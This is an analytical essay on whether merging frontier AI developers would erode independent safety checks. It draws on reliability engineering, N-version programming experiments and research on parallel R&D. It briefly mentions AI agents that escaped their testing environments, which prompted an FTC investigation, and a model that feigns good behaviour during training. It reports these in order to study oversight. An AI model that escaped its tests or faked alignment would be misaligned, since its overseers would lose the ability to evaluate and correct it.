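# Correlated error and the loss of independent checks when frontier AI is consolidated

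## What consolidating frontier AI would mean, and who checks developers today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. A developer begins with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Further training then turns the result into a usable product, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Everything built on one pre-trained model starts with what that model has learned, including its faults, although later training can correct some of them.

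Many people in the industry expect this work to lead, perhaps within the decade, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. AGI would make misalignment more serious. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Nobody knows how hard this will be to prevent in systems more capable than people. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

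Consolidation means leaving only one project in a country or alliance to do frontier pre-training. Critics object that a single project would have one set of blind spots and no other safety approaches to compensate for them. It would also end the rivalry that gives competent outsiders a reason to look for its mistakes, and probably much of the criticism from independent researchers. Supporters answer that a merger would pool scarce safety staff and stop companies from duplicating work on new capabilities. It would also leave fewer organisations that could cause a disaster for everyone else.

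### One project doing the pre-training

This distinction comes from Davidson and Hadshar's *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, first released in December 2024. They consider two routes to a single project, in which either the existing projects merge or all but the leader shut down. "Western" in the title means, in practice, American, because Google DeepMind has most of its data centres in the United States and they assume that AGI will arrive too soon for a plausible developer to emerge outside the US and China.

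Strict regulation falls outside the definition, because several projects could still be doing pre-training even if a government set safety standards for every developer or required its permission for any larger training run. One reader who replied to Davidson and Hadshar disagreed, arguing that development is already centralised in effect if a central body decides who may train which models, when and by what methods. That is a fair point about power and about blind spots, since a licensing body that overlooks a danger in one application will probably overlook it in all of them. But the narrower definition works better for the question of independent checks, because licensing leaves several technical staffs who have trained their own models and could recognise a fault in someone else's, while a merger leaves only one.

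Ownership is separate from consolidation. If a state bought half of every developer but each company kept training its own models, nothing would be consolidated. A private merger of all the developers would be consolidation without state ownership. Davidson and Hadshar think either of their routes would need substantial US government involvement, possibly amounting to effective nationalisation, though they consider the milder end of that range more likely.

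### The forms a merger could take

The most discussed form of consolidation is a government program. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses one in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. The legal basis would be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. If the government used those powers to take up the computing resources needed to train a frontier model, nobody else could train one. The result would be close to nationalisation even if the companies kept their owners. The feasibility of such a move is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

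Companies could also merge, either voluntarily or on a government's orders. A voluntary merger would run into antitrust law, and it might not last. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can enter, take half the market and still cover its costs. So even a voluntary merger would probably need a law to keep newcomers out.

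An international project would put several governments jointly in charge of the single pre-training effort. This is easy to confuse with international inspection. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes the interest in an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Such an agency would check developers in many countries and train no models itself, so it would not consolidate frontier AI.

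Davidson and Hadshar suggest a more limited version of consolidation as a way to restrain a single project's power. The project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Several firms would then again have a commercial reason to find faults. But their models would all share a lineage, meaning the base model and training history from which an AI model descends, so a fault in the base could reach every firm's products.

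### From a 2024 recommendation to December 2026

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress each year, gave the idea official standing by recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025, as Gibbons recounts, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Neither phrase necessarily implies a merger, because a government can pay for a race by hiring several companies as contractors. Wright's department later came to lead a large AI program, the Genesis Mission, but its purpose is different. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes it as 278 projects that use AI to speed up scientific research.

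Public argument in 2026 was mostly about ownership. In May the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) replied in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own 50 percent of the large AI companies. The press also reported that senior Trump administration officials were holding preliminary talks with developers about the government taking shares or part of the profits.

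Adam Thierer attacked all of these ideas in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns a company outright, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes a stake or a share of profits. Thierer mainly argues that markets are a process of discovery, in which firms try different ideas and competition shows which of them work. Under state control, officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop. Thierer worries more about innovation, competition and free speech than about safety. The reasoning applies to safety methods only if separate developers try different ones, which is an empirical question.

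The journalist Spencer Ackerman took the other side in October. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues for taking it out of the hands of a few very rich owners. He criticises a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which he says regulators could block a model's release only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do about $1 billion of damage. He also complains that the public has "no visibility into the labs" and so cannot judge whether the companies' warnings are sincere. This complaint about secrecy bears most directly on independent checks. A nationalised developer could open its records to outsiders or classify them, and a program modelled on the Manhattan Project would classify them.

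At the start of December 2026, the frontier developers are still separate companies, and federal policy relies largely on their cooperation. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order on what the administration now calls "super intelligence", and the White House presented an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord is one page long and has no penalties or timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Trump announced the Force within days of meeting the companies' leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation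 of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, but it has no budget and no statutory authority.

Congress may go further. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) found Congress and the president far from agreement on the government's role. It asked for a commission to work out options and for an immediate requirement that developers accept embedded independent reviewers. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and urged a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Only a president can formally declare such an emergency, but *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) notes that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him from January.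 None of these measures would merge developers. A pause of the kind Sanders wants is closer to an alternative to consolidation, since it would stop a single government project just as it would stop five companies.

### Who checks a developer now

An independent check is a review by people or systems that make different errors, have different incentives and answer to different superiors than whoever or whatever did the work. By that standard, the current checks on frontier developers vary in how independent they are.

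A developer's own safety staff see a model first. They are also the least independent reviewers, because the developer pays them and they have usually learned their trade on its models. Rival developers have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to publicise them, but they can mostly examine only what a competitor has released. External evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models or review safety claims on terms they must agree with the developer. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute do similar work with public money. Academics study whatever models they can access.

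Other checks depend on disclosure. Employees sometimes speak out. Jacob Coxon, for example, quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Ackerman. Journalists report such accounts to the public. Courts, and regulators who can go to court, can demand information that a company would rather keep private. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and an evaluator, METR, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments.

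Merging developers and imposing secrecy would affect these checks differently. Proposals modeled on the Manhattan Project include both, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

| Check | Merger without secrecy | Secrecy without a merger | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own safety staff | Survives, as one staff in place of several | Survives, cut off from outside colleagues | Survives |
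| Rival developers | Ends, except for foreign rivals | Weakens, because rivals cannot test unreleased models | Ends |
| External evaluators | Survives, with a single client | Ends, unless evaluators get security clearances | Could survive with clearances |
| Government institutes | Survives, but loses independence if the government runs the project | Survives for cleared officials | Could survive, with the same loss |
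| Academics | Survives if the project gives them access | Ends, apart from a few cleared advisers | Ends, with the same exception |
| Employees who speak out | Weakens, because a dissenter has no rival to join | Ends as public speech; internal channels can remain | Internal channels only |
| Courts and regulators | Survives, though a government project may have legal immunities | Weakens, because evidence is hard to obtain | Weakens further |
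| Press | Survives, with fewer competing sources | Mostly ends, leaks aside | Mostly ends |

Merging the American developers would by itself remove only one check, their scrutiny of each other, but it is the one that combines expertise with a motive to find fault. Davidson and Hadshar count its loss among the disadvantages of a single project. Foreign developers would remain. A Chinese company might well find a flaw in an American model, but it would have less reason to report it than an American competitor has today, and the Chinese government might prefer to exploit it.

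Secrecy does wider damage. Companies already guard their methods and unreleased models, and Ackerman's complaint is about private firms. Under classification, an employee who disclosed secrets would risk prison rather than a lawsuit. But a government can decide how much to classify, and it can give clearances to outside evaluators. It can also set up internal checks. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding authority, a specialised internal audit, an anonymous channel for dissent by technical staff, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. All of these could work in a merged, secret project, though their independence would depend on whom they answered to.

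If a government ran a project itself, its institutes and regulators would be reviewing the work of their own superiors. A mild version of this problem has already appeared without any merger. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Stan points out that Ferguson is therefore investigating two of the companies the Force is meant to coordinate with.

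Merging and secrecy also can't be fully separated in practice. A company with competitors has to sell its best models to keep up, and once a model is on sale, academics, journalists and rivals can examine it. Davidson and Hadshar observe that a single project would have no such incentive. It could keep its most advanced systems for internal use, and outside reviewers would then be unable to examine them even if nothing were classified, unless the law that created the project required it to give reviewers access.

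## How shared errors reduce the value of a second check

A merger changes how many reviewers look at a frontier model, and it can also change how alike those reviewers are. If two reviewers overlook the same flaws, the second adds little. Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mainly in aircraft, power stations and software. They usually study parts that fail rather than people who miss flaws, but most of the arithmetic is the same.

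### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose each of n reviewers misses a dangerous flaw with probability p. If their errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is pⁿ. With p = 0.2, one reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws, two together miss 4 percent, and three together miss 0.8 percent.

Engineers put backups in critical systems because two parts that fail independently will rarely fail together. Multiplying the parts' failure probabilities also gives regulators figures that they could never get from testing. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) takes two parts that each fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Multiplying gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail, without the need for 100 million trials, but this figure is right only if the parts fail independently. A Boeing 747 can fly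 on one of its four engines, and the aviation industry thought a failure of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any such reading as an instrument fault. In June 1982, volcanic ash clogged all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

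For two reviewers, a single number captures the departure from independence. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The chance that both miss is then

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The p² term is the share of flaws both reviewers would miss if their errors were independent, and the rest is the extra joint misses that come from the overlap in their errors. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.25, both reviewers miss 8 percent of flaws, twice the 4 percent expected under independence. Once one reviewer has missed a flaw, the chance that the other misses it too is 40 percent instead of 20. If each reviewer tends to catch what the other overlooks, the correlation is negative and the share of flaws both miss falls below p².

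Pairwise correlations don't settle how three or more reviewers will do together, so engineers often use a cruder tool, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each reviewer's misses comes from a common cause that defeats everyone, while the rest are independent. The chance that all n reviewers miss a flaw is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If a quarter of misses are shared (β = 0.25) and each reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws (p = 0.2), about 5.3 percent of flaws get past all three reviewers (0.05 + 0.15³). That is nearly seven times the 0.8 percent expected if their errors were independent. A fourth reviewer lowers the figure only to 5.1 percent, and adding more cannot lower it below βp, which is 5 percent here.

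| Reviewers | No shared misses | β = 0.07 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

Two fully independent reviewers, with a joint miss rate of 4 percent, therefore do better than any number of reviewers who share a quarter of their misses. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) reports that in 1981 engineers had some hardware data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. Nobody has established a comparable range for people reviewing AI models. Littlewood also doubts that β stays fixed as reliability improves. Shared faults may differ in kind from individual ones, in which case improving each component would remove the individual faults and leave most of the shared ones.

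These figures also assume that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop or at least delay a release. If a developer acted only when a majority of its reviewers objected, three independent reviewers would let through 10.4 percent of flaws instead of 0.8 percent.

### Programs written separately that failed together

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's wing-flap controls and some Swedish railway signals relied on pairs of separately written programs.

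*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. To qualify, it had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program and hidden the shared failures that the experiment was designed to detect. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases.

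Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the 1,255, and eight failed on two of them. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain the joint failures.

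About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact mathematics but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and attributed these faults to gaps in the students' understanding. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group contained several of the shared faults.

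Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment does have limits, since the programmers were students, the longest program ran to about 1,000 lines, and every program solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not carry over to other programs. They called the method less reliable than the independence formula predicts, but not useless.

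In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The joint failures again exceeded what independence predicts. Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs under majority voting, and the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this large gain came from outvoting one very bad program that had failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Voting did not remove the mistakes that many programs shared. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 cases each on average, and no group failed on more than 419.

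### Some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate work does not produce separate errors. For every input x that a program might receive, they define θ(x) as the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would get that input wrong. If two programmers are picked at random and never communicate, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

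p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so programs will fail together more often than chance predicts, although nobody has copied from anybody.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose that 80 percent of flaws are easy and a reviewer misses 5 percent of them, while the other 20 percent are subtle and a reviewer misses 80 percent of those. Each reviewer still misses 20 percent of flaws overall. But two reviewers both miss 13 percent, and three all miss about 10 percent, compared with 0.8 percent under independence. Adding reviewers keeps helping in this model, because no flaw is invisible to everyone, but it takes ten to reduce the share they all miss to about 2 percent.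 If the reviewers decide by majority vote, adding more of them makes the panel more likely to miss the subtle flaws, because each reviewer will probably miss them.

Littlewood reasons that if one version has failed on an input, the input was probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail too. He also complains that builders of such systems used "independent" loosely, to describe how the versions were developed, the versions themselves and how they failed. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI companies. Two developers can have separate owners, staffs and offices and still overlook the same problem, because it is hard to spot for anyone with the training their staffs share.

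### Methods that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from one population and worked however they liked. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams required to use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another, so each method has its own θ. The joint failure rate becomes the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both. Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model, this covariance can be negative, so two teams with suitably different methods can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

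Suppose two review methods each miss 20 percent of flaws overall. One misses 5 percent of the flaws in a model's training data and 35 percent of the flaws in its behaviour under pressure, and the other has those rates reversed. If the two kinds of flaw are equally common and the methods' errors are independent within each kind, both methods miss the same flaw 1.75 percent of the time. That is less than half the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent across all flaws.

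Such pairs can exist in theory, but finding them is harder. For systems that need only one working version, Littlewood and Miller derived the best way to allocate methods among versions. For systems that need two out of three, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can verify in practice. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later extension of this work, examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but possibly also less diverse. AI developers who all tune their models against the same public safety tests could face the same trade-off.

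Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to the methods developers use to prevent misalignment. If ten methods each have a 10 percent chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10 percent. Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Three cheap methods that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a model, have mostly different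 weaknesses. The comparison relies on judgements from the literature rather than measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

A merger doesn't necessarily end diversity. Littlewood and Miller's result depends on someone requiring the teams to work differently, which the manager of a single project could do. Competing companies have no shared manager. They may try different methods in search of an advantage, or they may all settle on the cheapest ones. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid safer but costlier methods for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue them. But the manager of a single project could also standardise on one method, which is cheaper than paying for several.

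### Safeguards that backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra reviewer can be worse than useless. American officials were then responding to the September 11 attacks by adding guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, through common-cause errors, shirking and overcompensation.

Sagan illustrates common-cause errors with the number of engines on a large aircraft, in extracts that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or start a fire that destroys them. Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If engines rarely fail, an aircraft with two engines is then about a fifth less likely to crash than an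 aircraft with one, while an aircraft with three is about a fifth more likely to crash than an aircraft with one. Boeing used this type of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. An extra AI developer is similarly both a check on the others and another possible source of disaster.

Shirking happens because people, unlike engines, know about each other. A reviewer who expects five colleagues to look at the same document may read it less carefully. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman (2004), *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the crash. That is a guess, and a blind spot the reviewers shared would explain the crash equally well.

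Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Sagan interprets the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was a backup for the first. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the contractor wanted to postpone because of the cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had stiffened both rings, which made this a common-cause failure as well. Others blame the decision on pressure to launch on time, or on a culture that had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal, so Challenger is weaker evidence for overcompensation than for common-cause failure.

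The numbers behind Sagan's warning about guards are assumptions as well. In the shirking model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84 percent, and is useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed only the form of the penalty, so that each new guard cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The force then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. With a 5 percent penalty, it climbs to almost 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn pointed out that there was no public data on which penalty is right, and that large groups can introduce protections that small ones can't staff, such as a rule that nobody works alone on a critical task. Ghaffarzadegan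 (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, common-cause error and shirking. In the simulation, overcompensation alone was not enough to produce a backfire. A simulation can establish that a mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is among real guards or reviewers.

### What a merger could change

Consolidation can change both the number of reviewers and how much their errors overlap, and the overlap may matter more. If reviewers share a quarter of their misses, going from four reviewers to three lets few additional flaws through. If the merger also raised that share to 40 percent, because the remaining reviewers now trained on the same models and reported to the same managers, the flaws that all of them missed would rise from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. A merged project that kept fewer reviewers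 but made them work in deliberately different ways could have better checks than several companies whose reviewers think alike.

Supporters of a merger would add that pooling scarce experts should make each review better. Review quality matters as much as overlap, since with several reviewers the chance that all of them miss a flaw is close to βp, where p is each reviewer's miss rate and β is the portion of those misses that all reviewers share. Halving p while doubling β leaves that chance roughly unchanged. However, Littlewood doubted that β is constant. If better staff mostly learn to catch flaws that another reviewer would have caught anyway, p will fall but the shared misses will remain.

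How much overlap a merger could add depends on how much already exists between separately built models and their developers. Developers can measure this overlap for ordinary flaws by planting known faults and recording which reviewers miss the same ones, much as Bunn proposed using mock attacks to test how well guard forces perform. They may not be able to measure it for rare and catastrophic failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, no feasible amount of testing can show that separately written programs fail independently, and that the informal arguments for assuming independence are too weak. A developer that relies on several reviewers to prevent a catastrophe therefore has to base its case for their independence on how they work and what they know, because it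 won't have a record of failures to use as evidence.

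## The case for keeping separate developers

Nobody knows which method of preventing misalignment will work on systems more capable than people, or whether any current method will. People who want to keep the frontier developers separate argue that this uncertainty is a reason to try several approaches at once. They also say that rivals have the skill and the motive to expose each other's failings, and that a single chain of command tends to silence the people who notice problems.

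### Paying for more than one approach

The economic version of this argument comes from weapons procurement. Around 1960 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, studied when a buyer should pay several teams to work on the same problem in parallel. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes Nelson's main example, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and shows whether its design is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good.

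| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two in parallel | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four in parallel | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

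The second prototype cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60 percent to 36 percent, which saves $12 million on average and costs $10 million. The last row is Scherer's correction, which adds an option Nelson had left out, trying designs in turn and stopping at the first good one. This strategy is the cheapest but also the slowest, and on these figures it is best only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

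Trying safety methods in turn is attractive only if there is time for a second attempt and the first failure is survivable. Someone who expects AGI soon, and fears that the first sign of a failed method would be a disaster, will prefer to try them in parallel. But the example also assumes that a prototype shows which design is good. Nobody has an equivalent test for methods meant to control systems that don't exist yet, so a developer with five methods may still choose the wrong one.

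Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, considered parallel work most clearly justified when the advance sought is large, the best route is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Preventing misalignment fits the first two conditions well. The third gives less support to keeping companies separate, because a safety method usually costs little to try compared with pre-training a frontier model. That is a reason to try many methods, but not necessarily to pre-train many models.

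A single project can also pursue several approaches at once. Scherer recounts that Manhattan Project officials initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites, but less than a year later officials cancelled its production plant. So the argument for separate owners needs a reason to doubt that one manager would keep funding several approaches.

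### Who would split the effort

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photography or a less promising method, building models by guesswork. Every chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, but only the models would have worked, so they never find the structure.

Suppose that n researchers working on a method have a chance p(1 − e^(−kn)) of success, where p is the most the method could ever offer and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the two methods can succeed. With N researchers in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is

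n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' limits. Splitting the group is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. That happens when there are many researchers, when effort pays off quickly or when the methods are almost equally promising.

With 20 researchers, k = 0.1, and limits of 60 percent and 30 percent, the chance of success is 52 percent if everyone works on the better method. It rises to 59 percent if seven of them work on the other method instead.

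Kitcher suggests that ambition can produce such a split without anyone planning it. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being the discoverer, each person using a crowded method has a poor chance of winning. In the example, prize-seekers would settle with 18 on one method and two on the other. Their chance of success would be 56 percent, which would achieve about half of the possible gain. Kitcher shows that they come closer to the ideal split when effort produces results quickly and the methods have similar prospects.

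Rivalry works less well when a method produces nothing until enough people work on it. A researcher who switches alone achieves nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is laboratories whose directors can move a whole team at once. Frontier developers resemble these laboratories because each has its own staff and computers, and its leaders can commit both to a method that the rest of the industry considers second best.

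In Kitcher's paper, however, the best division of scientists among theories is the one that an imaginary "philosopher-monarch" would order, with complete control of the scientists and perfect judgement of each theory's merits. The director of a single AI project would have much of that control. Defenders of separate developers doubt that anyone has that judgement, at least for misalignment, where experts disagree about how hard the problem is.

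Research on ordinary company mergers gives this view some support. Letina's *The road not taken* models how firms choose research projects and finds that a merger reduces the variety of projects, which favours keeping AI developers separate, but also reduces duplicated work, which favours consolidation. Haucap and Stiebale (2023) reviewed studies of completed mergers and found that the vast majority of those on mergers between competitors report large negative effects on innovation, while results for product variety were mixed. Kern and Ackermann (2014), in *Shedding Some Light on the Dark Matter of Competition*, warn that a merger may also make the firms' research programmes more alike. However, *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that although uncertainty justifies some duplication, competing firms may still do too much of it. All these studies concern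 research that firms hope to profit from, so their findings may not apply to safety methods, from which a company may profit little, particularly if its competitors can copy them.

### How a well-informed group settles too early

Competing companies hide results from each other, which can sometimes help, as Zollman found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, even though it looks wasteful. In his example, four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment seems more likely to be better. The new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it both get discouraging results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

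| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Treatment used | Belief after everyone shares results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

By Bayes' rule, each discouraging result multiplies a researcher's odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Two results reduce them to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46, so D gives up on the new treatment along with everyone else. Nobody will discover the mistake, because using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one. If D had seen only one discouraging result, D's belief would have fallen to 0.56, and D would have kept testing and might have found the truth. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

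Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results reached the right answer more often, but much more slowly, than groups in which everyone saw every result.

Later work narrowed this result considerably. Zollman had used treatments with success rates of 50 percent and 50.1 percent, which are very hard to tell apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with other values. For ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of limited sharing fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. Larger groups gained little from limited sharing even with Zollman's original success rates. With 100 researchers, full sharing led to the right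 answer in 99.12 percent of runs, after an average of 20 rounds, while limited sharing led to it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting what researchers share helps only when a problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data and options of similar quality. They also think hard problems have better remedies. Researchers can share everything and still avoid settling too early if some are stubborn, or if the group demands more evidence before dropping an idea.

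In models and experiments, groups consistently do better on hard problems if their members disagree for a while, according to Zollman's review *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025). Easy problems show little of this benefit. The drawbacks are slower agreement and, with some methods of preserving disagreement, polarisation. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many known ways of improving teamwork succeed because they keep different solutions under consideration until the group agrees.

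There is also some evidence from real science. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a study of published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from centralised research communities were much less likely to replicate, which the paper attributes to experiments not being independent of each other. Centralised communities may differ from others in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap centralisation caused.

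Preventing misalignment is probably hard in the sense these models use, since few groups work on frontier AI and there is no data on systems far more capable than people. But the models describe who sees whose results, which is separate from who owns the groups. Companies that hire each other's staff and read the same papers may already share enough to converge, while a single project could keep its teams from seeing each other's results. Today's industry may most closely resemble the arrangement in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023), where tightly connected groups exchange information with each other only occasionally. In that model, these groups do much better than a fully connected population, because each group can settle on a different action and still learn from the others.

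### Rivals who would recognise malpractice

Competition can push developers to neglect safety, but Davidson and Hadshar list three ways it could instead lead to what they call a race to the top. Developers may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products. They add that the last works only if customers want safety and can tell which products have it.

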